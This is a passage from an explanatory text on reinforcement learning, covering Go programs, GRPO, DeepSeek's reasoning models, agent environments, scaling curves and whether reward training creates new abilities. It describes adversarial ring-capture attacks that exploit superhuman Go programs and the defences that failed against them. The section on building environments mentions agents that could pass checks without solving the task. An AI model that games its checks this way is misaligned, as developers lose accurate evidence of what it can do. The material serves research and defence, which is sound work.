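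In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and a system from OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *AlphaProof at the IMO*. By late 2026, AI was proving results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

A program can be far stronger than any person and still have a weakness that people can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by an AlphaZero-style loop. They trained an adversary with a similar loop, but had it play against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. During search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

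The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

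Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, at 4,096 simulations per move, is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary beat it in 97% of games at that setting. Even with ten million simulations, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo but is not good at Go. It loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. People can copy its attack, though. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, gennan mentions that an ordinary amateur, ranked 5 kyu, had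 also reported a successful attempt. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works on at least five other superhuman programs.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its self-play games. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary almost every time. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

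In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, and newly trained adversaries beat all three. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long, but a new adversary still won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, which would give away two stones for no good reason.

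The team next tried to defend KataGo by repeatedly training it against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the new KataGo. After nine rounds, the final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations by using another kind of ring. A person who knows the trick can defend against all these rings about equally well, so KataGo had evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

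The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The new program played at a professional level, but it also lost to ring attacks.

With the type of network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only meets its own style of play may learn a way of judging whether stones are safe that works in the positions it produces but fails on rings. Tesauro warned of a very similar problem in 1995. The explanation remains a suspicion because the team reached it by elimination and did not train a comparable program without self-play. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo is clearly far from that, although its superhuman results against ordinary opponents did not reveal the problem.

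Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. This may make a program harder to exploit, but it takes more computation. AlphaProof has some protection that Go programs lack, because Lean checks every finished proof. A blind spot in AlphaProof's network could make it miss a proof, but Lean would still reject a false one.

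## How is reinforcement learning applied to language models?

AlphaProof used search to find proofs in a formal language. Most language models that learn from reward instead write complete answers in ordinary text, without search, and a program checks the results.

### Writing as a series of actions

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program that runs the model draws one at random from those probabilities. A language model is therefore already a policy. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The environment merely adds each token to the text. The reward usually comes at the end: for example, 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. (When developers train on human preferences instead,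 a second model that predicts people's ratings supplies the reward.)

A network with random weights would almost never earn a reward, because it would produce text at random, like Alexander's typist. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that learning from reward alone is not yet practical for language models.

A base model starts from a much better position. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that a model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, at the start of its reinforcement learning. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include at least one right answer 93% of the time. DeepSeek attributes this head start to the large amount of mathematics and code in the base model's training text.

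### Group-relative policy optimisation

PPO needs a critic, which for a language model is usually a second network of about the same size. The critic has to predict from a half-written answer whether the finished answer will be correct, even though the model may later find a mistake and start again. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers developed, replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same question.

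For each question q, the model writes a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO then maximises

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ { min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ } ]

The part with the clip is PPO's objective. Here ρᵢ is the probability of the answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The last term discourages the model from moving too far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself:

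Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ | q)/π(oᵢ | q) − ln[ π_ref(oᵢ | q)/π(oᵢ | q) ] − 1

D is 0 when both models give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then pushes up the probability of the two right answers and pushes down that of the six wrong ones. Other results give these advantages:

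| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, because every reward equals the mean. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get every answer wrong in 92% of its groups. If it solves the problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups will be all correct or all wrong. The problems therefore have to match the model's ability, as opponents do in self-play.

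Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes and rare failures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) drops the division and only subtracts the mean. The mean includes the answer's own reward, so it is not quite the independent baseline that Williams's proof requires. But in a group of eight, the result is 7/8 of what subtracting the average of the other seven rewards would give, so the update is still in the right direction on average.

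DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a set of mathematics problems. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how far it relies on its critic's predictions. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common value of λ = 0.95, but almost as well at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. GRPO's main advantage is thus that it needs no critic, which saves memory, computation and tuning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

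In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, and *Nature* published the work later that year. Developers usually train a base model to imitate worked solutions before using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model explored.

DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. The reward gave equal weight to using the markers and to being right. A program compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran code on test cases. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training lasted 10,400 steps, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. This took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, not counting the base model.

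R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition held after the base model's training text ended, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the improvement.

The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged only after step 8,000. Part of the progress came from the developers doubling the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped. The base model had also been trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up some of these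 habits by imitation. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, after which it scored 59.0% on the same competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, and further rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning, with some rewards based on human preferences, raised it to 79.8%. By December 2025, a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had scored 93.1% on the 2025 competition.

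### Agents that act over many steps

R1-Zero wrote an answer and stopped, whereas an agent that repairs software or researches a question on the web acts many times and sees the results as it goes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that passes the model's commands to tools and manages the text the model receives. If the model writes a search query, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there.

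The environment now adds text too, but training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote. The tools' responses drop out of the gradient for the same reason the environment's probabilities did in Williams's formula.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents (2026)* describes a small example in which models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights learn to plan trips. For each of about 1,000 tasks, GRPO compares eight attempts, each with up to 60 tool calls and 30,000 tokens. Another language model converts the finished plan into a standard format so that a program can check it against the traveller's requirements.

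Reinforcement learning is again hard to start when models must use tools, because ordinary text contains few records of agents carrying out tasks. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage of "mid-training" on such records before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used a less resource-intensive method for V3.2, instructing a model that could already reason and use tools separately to do both at once. The model managed this only occasionally, but often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

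### Building environments and checkers

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines each task as a problem, an environment and a system for verifying the result. For programming, much of this already exists on GitHub, where developers share code, report faults and submit repairs. For V3.2, DeepSeek collected millions of reported faults with their repairs. A language model agent then installed the software each project needed and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the human repair made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed. The agent in training gets the faulty code and must produce its own repair.

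Many office tasks have no tests, so DeepSeek had an agent create both the tasks and the checks. To make a travel-planning environment, for example, the agent collects data on hotels, restaurants and attractions in a database and writes tools for searching it. It proposes a simple task and writes two programs, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises either program until the solution passes. Then it makes the task harder and repeats the process.

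One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip that doesn't repeat any city, hotel or restaurant, and where the meal budget for the second day depends on the price of that night's hotel. Planning such a trip is much harder than checking whether a plan meets these requirements.

DeepSeek then had its model try the tasks and kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These were still hard. On a sample of 50, the model DeepSeek had used to create them solved 12%, and the best commercial model it tested solved 62%. The filter removes tasks that are impossible or have faulty checks, but also tasks that are too hard for the current model, so developers need new tasks as the model improves.

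By September 2026, inspecting tasks had become a large part of the work. For V4.1-Flash, one agent designs a programming task from a real project, and another builds it and removes any traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts to look for mistakes in the task and ways to pass the checks without solving it. A repair agent fixes the faults and adjusts checks that are too easy or too hard.

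Training in more environments generally helps, with diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) trained models on up to 1,978 environments and tested them on four kinds of tool use. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, but most of the improvement came from the first 500. Generating an environment costs $4.10, compared with $0.18 for a task in an existing one, according to *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper still ranks adding environments as the best investment, and calculates that this would change only if each cost about $40.

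### Which step deserves the credit?

GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so when one disastrous tool call makes an episode fail, training also penalizes the sensible calls in it.

Learning still works on average, because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts. Suppose an agent runs the tests before submitting its code in half its attempts, and succeeds in 40% of those and 20% of the others. The overall success rate is 30%, so each success has an advantage of +0.7 and each failure −0.3 (without dividing by the standard deviation). The average advantage is +0.1 for attempts with tests and −0.1 for those without. Training therefore favours running the tests, but the difference is small compared with the variation between individual attempts.

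The version of GRPO that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses averages the objective over the tokens in each attempt, so the attempt's length also affects how much each token counts. Each token in a failed 10,000-token attempt gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token attempt. Researchers are refining GRPO. *ToolVerse* (2026), for example, reports that a modified version learned faster and more steadily than the original on long tool-use tasks.

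Long episodes also cause delays. Some attempts take far longer than others, and making all the processors wait for the slowest would leave most of them idle. Developers therefore keep training while attempts are still running, so some of the data come from an older policy. GRPO avoids the deadly triad because it does not bootstrap, but stale data can still destabilise it. To reduce this instability in V3.2, DeepSeek ignored failed attempts that the current policy had become much less likely to produce.

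### How large is this training?

R1-Zero's training from reward used only 3.75% as much computation as the base model's training on text, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They also report that computation for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Developers of models with downloadable weights have disclosed more detail, including Xiaomi in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026):

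| Model | Date | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 101,000 processor-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% of the cost of training on text; about 85,000 agent tasks |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | Over 100,000 programming tasks; over 10,000 containers running at once |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Millions of sandboxes running at once |

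A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside it. Containers are a common way to build one, and DeepSeek fits more than 2,500 of them on one machine.

DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithm for V4.1-Flash and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage to more, better and more varied tasks and environments. The model's scores on programming benchmarks kept rising as training continued. When separate runs had improved in different ways, DeepSeek merged their weights and started new runs from the merged model.

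### A curve with a ceiling

To plan such spending, developers would like to predict a long run from its beginning. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

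Suppose a model starts at 30% accuracy, its ceiling A is 60%, and C_mid is 4,000 processor-hours. Accuracy reaches 45% at 4,000 hours, whatever B is. At 16,000 hours, it is 54% if B is 1 and 58% if B is 2. A higher B brings the model close to its ceiling sooner, but only a higher A lets it pass 60%.

The study used more than 400,000 processor-hours, mostly to train a model of 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems and measured accuracy on them every 100 steps. They first tested design choices separately in runs of about 4,000 hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. The largest run took 100,000 hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. These were the main effects:

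| Design choice | Ceiling A | Steepness B |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | – |
| CISPO instead of a GRPO-style clipped objective | Much higher | – |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower progress at first |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Lower |
| Sending new weights to the answer-writing processors at once | About the same | Much higher |
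| How to scale the advantages | About the same | About the same |

Arithmetic matters because the program that generates the answers and the one that does the training calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights, which distorts the ratio ρ. The CISPO objective limits how much weight ρ can give a token but lets every token contribute to the gradient, whereas PPO's clip can remove a token's contribution. Leaving out groups in which every answer earned the same reward also raised the maximum performance that training could reach.

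However, the effect of a choice depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time, the ceiling barely changed, and most of the differences were in steepness. Even the change in arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model. This is compatible with DeepSeek's view that data now matter more than algorithms, as long as the algorithm is already good.

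The comparison also supports the Bitter Lesson, since some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more. The curve predicts accuracy only on problems like those in training. With small batches, accuracy stalled on other tests but kept rising on the held-out problems.

### A straight line before the ceiling

A developer can estimate the ceiling reliably only if the run is long enough for the curve to flatten, and most of Shen and colleagues' runs were not. They instead used a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

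R(C) = R_ref + b(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R_ref is the accuracy at a chosen amount of computation, C_ref, and each tenfold increase in computation adds b to the accuracy. The line approximates the sigmoid over a limited range. In the example with B = 1, a line touching the curve at 4,000 hours rises by 17 percentage points per tenfold increase. At 8,000 hours, both give about 50%. At 40,000 hours, the line gives 62%, which is above the ceiling, while the curve gives 57%.

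Shen and colleagues studied how training on text affects later learning from reward. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict moves in human chess games, because repeated experiments with large language models would cost too much. They then used examples to train the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and finally trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a completely correct solution and 0 otherwise.

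Models that predicted human moves better were more accurate after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models trained on more human games also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement, b, and the logarithm of the amount of data. Imitation therefore seems to help beyond the first few rewards.

The best share of computation to devote to reinforcement learning still grew with the total budget. For a model of 20 million weights, it rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. As with the chess models, training a language model of 1 billion weights on more text led to higher accuracy after reinforcement learning and to faster improvement. The text was mostly mathematical, and the amount ranged from 10 to 200 billion tokens.

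## Does reward training create new abilities in a language model?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero became much better at competition mathematics during reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree about how such improvements happen. Training may have taught the model new ways to reason. Or the base model, which had only learned to predict text, may already have been able to reason in these ways but rarely did, and training made it do so more often. Researchers call the second process "sharpening". If sharpening is all that reward training does, a model cannot improve itself far beyond what its base model could already do.

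### How extra attempts can reverse a ranking

The usual test gives both models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it solves it within k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, and the trained model with probabilities 0.95 and 0. Averaged over both problems, pass@k is:

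| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The trained model is nearly twice as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it by the fifth. With many attempts, the comparison depends on the hardest problems. The base model has a 1% chance of solving the hard problem on each attempt, which gives it a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, while the trained model never solves it.

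### The case for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained on verifiable rewards, which are computed by an automatic check. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models solved more with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the Minerva benchmark than its trained version. Tests of programming and visual reasoning gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already learned to follow instructions.

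In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems a model almost always solved and the number it never solved. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem its trained version solved. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, though this check covered only two problems.

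The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, including PPO and GRPO, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was about 43 points below the base model's pass@256. Making the trained model's output more random did not close the gap at large k either. However, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions clearly beat its base model at all values of k. Imitation can therefore add abilities, but it requires a stronger model to imitate.

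*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains the reversal by assuming that different problems share solution strategies. Training raises the probability of strategies that often earn reward. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other strategies become rarer, even on problems that only they can solve. In the example above, a strategy that works on the first problem can become so likely that the model rarely tries the only one that works on the second.

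Some of this narrowing may be avoidable. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) calculate some updates at nearby weights where the loss is worse, which steers training away from solutions that depend on very exact weights. They report that this raised pass@256 for GRPO and two related methods without reducing single-attempt accuracy. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training, better exploration or many-step interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

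### A few decisions that the base model would not make

To find out what training changes, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model and its trained version write answers together. The base model, Qwen3-4B, wrote most of the text. At each position, a program compared the token that each model considered most likely, and wherever they differed, it used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per answer. The table shows accuracy on 120 AIME problems:

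| Who chooses the tokens | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's top choice where the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the improvement. The trained model usually opens with "Alright", and borrowing that word alone recovered 35% of the improvement. Each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes after it, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

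In answers that solved problems the base model had failed, three quarters of the borrowed tokens only changed the wording. Others started a check. In one answer, after the text reached a total of 809, the trained model's next token was "Wait", followed by a check for double counting. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to make the base model write "Wait" at places where the trained model often does, accuracy fell to 4.5%. This suggests that the trained model had learned when a check was useful.

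Another experiment tested a simple form of sharpening, which makes the base model's more probable answers even more probable without any training. On an easier benchmark, sharpening recovered between 18% and 27% of the improvement, depending on the model. On AIME problems it gave no consistent improvement, but it also produced more repetitive and unfinished answers, which may have lowered its scores. This suggests that reward gives the model information that the base model's probabilities do not contain about which choices work.

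With 256 attempts per problem, the combined models solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model was within the margin of error, but the lead over the trained model was not. Combining the models can therefore preserve the benefit of the trained model's decisions with less loss of variety. Each attempt takes more computation because both models run for every token. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that training created reasoning unavailable to the base model.

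### Longer training and harder problems

The best-known evidence for new abilities comes from *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that prolonged training expanded the range of problems a model could solve. NVIDIA later acknowledged in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance stagnated or began to fall.

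*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models trained on program-writing puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls earned almost no reward for a long time, then abruptly began to solve the training problems. The paper takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. But sharpening could produce the same pattern. Because a policy gradient learns slowly from rare successes, an ability that the base model already had but almost never used would also seem to appear suddenly.

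A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked out some that it rarely or never solved. The model first imitated a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, then trained with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times, measuring difficulty again before each round.

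Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these, but they could no longer solve 38 problems that the base models had solved.

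The result shows that a small amount of teaching can make problems learnable through reward training, but it doesn't show what reward training can do alone. The main comparison left out models trained to imitate the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the teacher's share of the gain is unknown. Some starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B solved 20% of the MATH500 benchmark on its first attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of that model. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish answers and format them correctly.

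### Both effects in the same model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training can both widen and narrow what a single model solves. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave the base and trained models 1,024 attempts at each test problem:

| Test | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, trained | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, trained |
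|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The BoxNet puzzles require moving coloured boxes to their targets. Although the model had trained only on mathematics, it improved on these puzzles in both pass@1 and pass@k, at least up to 1,024 attempts. This is a counterexample to the claim in the subtitle of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k.

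After training, a second model, Gemma-3-12B, fell from 9.1% to 7.3% in single-attempt accuracy on BoxNet, but its pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. On one puzzle, the original model failed all 1,024 times and the trained one succeeded 749 times. Both could write plans in the required format, so the improvement did not come from formatting alone.

Training also reduced some abilities. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its pass@1 on CodeContests rose to 31.6%, but its pass@1024 fell to 60.5%. The base model had solved one of the problems in 375 of its 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first. After training, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs ran too slowly.

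### Did the model find new strategies?

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in each model's answers to 240 questions, using 16 answers per question. Another language model described the method in each answer, without information about which model had written it, and grouped similar methods. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained one, which is evidence for sharpening. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

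Such strategies may not be new to the model. A base model that uses a strategy in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of never using it in a set of 16. A second set of 16 answers from the base model would probably also contain strategies missing from the first.

One programming problem in the study was to find the places where one pattern of text appears close to another. All 16 of the base model's programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range to search. The base model could already write a binary search, since half of its answers to another problem used one. Training led the model to apply this technique to a problem where it had rarely or never done so. The resulting program is better, though whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

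Cheng and colleagues offer a theory in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics makes the model more likely to pick some strategies on other tasks too. Even if the model learns no new strategy, this shift can widen coverage by making a rare but effective strategy more likely, or narrow it by suppressing a strategy that a task needs.

### What happens outside mathematics

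The same theory predicts uneven effects on other subjects, and this is what Cheng and colleagues found. These are some of the scores after training on mathematics alone:

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Reasoning about plans (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
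| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The two models were trained on the same problems, but their results on planning and tool use moved in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't predict the side effects from the training data alone.

Some of the changes from reward training affect a model's habits more than its knowledge. In one tool-use task, the base Qwen model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same request but then generated further, made-up exchanges and repeated the request, so its answer was marked wrong.

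Imitation did more damage than reinforcement learning outside mathematics. After learning from 40,000 written solutions, Gemma got worse on all 14 non-mathematical tests and Qwen on 10 of them. But imitation helped Qwen's mathematics much more, raising its AIME 2024 score to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so this result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that a strong teacher can add more than reward training does.

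### What does a high pass@k mean?

A model given many attempts can reach a right answer by luck. The base model's perfect pass@1024 on GPQA-Diamond is almost no evidence of its knowledge of science, because the questions are multiple choice. With four options, random guessing would find the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time. Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a random guesser would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems.

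Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers to very hard problems were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K, an easier benchmark than the AIME, 24 of 25 such problems that the base model solved had at least one answer with valid reasoning. On the AIME, five of six did, leaving out one unclear case. The base models' successes in these samples were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, but the AIME sample is tiny. Programming tests are better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass them by chance.

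Small differences at large k are also unreliable. Qwen's changes in pass@1024 on the two AIME tests came from four problems, and on three of these the better model had only one to three correct answers out of 1,024. Neither change was statistically significant. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

Repeated failure can't prove that a model is incapable of producing an answer. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so in principle any base model could write any proof. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would then find the solution about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raised each probability to 90%, the model would succeed 12% of the time. This would count as sharpening, since every step was already possible, but in practice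 the model could now solve a problem it couldn't before.

Reward training can create a new ability only if the model succeeds, or earns partial credit, often enough to learn from its attempts. Training on easier problems that require some of the same decisions can help, which may be why training on mathematics made new BoxNet puzzles solvable.

The evidence suggests that reward training mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, and short training on one subject can make it lose rare solutions. But reward training can also help a model combine those abilities more reliably, so that it solves problems it could not practically solve before. How far this can go is uncertain, since most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and short answers without tools.

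### The open problems that AI solved in 2026

The strongest models have solved problems well beyond those in competitions. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution is an algorithm for linear programming, which is the task of finding the best plan under a set of linear limits. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which holds that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The proof checker Lean accepted the disproof.

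Nobody had solved these problems before, so the model cannot have copied the solutions from its training text. The solutions therefore show that language models can do more than repeat what people have written. They do not settle the dispute about sharpening, because a new proof can combine steps that a base model could already produce.

OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its success came from reward training. A larger base model, imitation of worked solutions, reinforcement learning and a large number of attempts at each problem could all have contributed. To separate their effects, researchers would need to give the base model the same tools and the same number of attempts, then see whether it also found the proofs.

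## Can agents set their own tasks and improve their own learning rules?

A model that learns from reward needs harder problems as it improves. So far, people have supplied these problems or built systems that supply them, such as AlphaProof's matchmaker. An agent that set its own tasks could do without much of this help, and it would need even less if it could improve its own learning rule or build a better successor.

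Researchers have made the most progress on getting agents to set their own tasks, though the gains usually stop after a few rounds. Google DeepMind has used agents' experience to discover a learning rule, but the agents that use the rule cannot change it. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, mostly by writing code and running experiments.

### A model that writes its own problems

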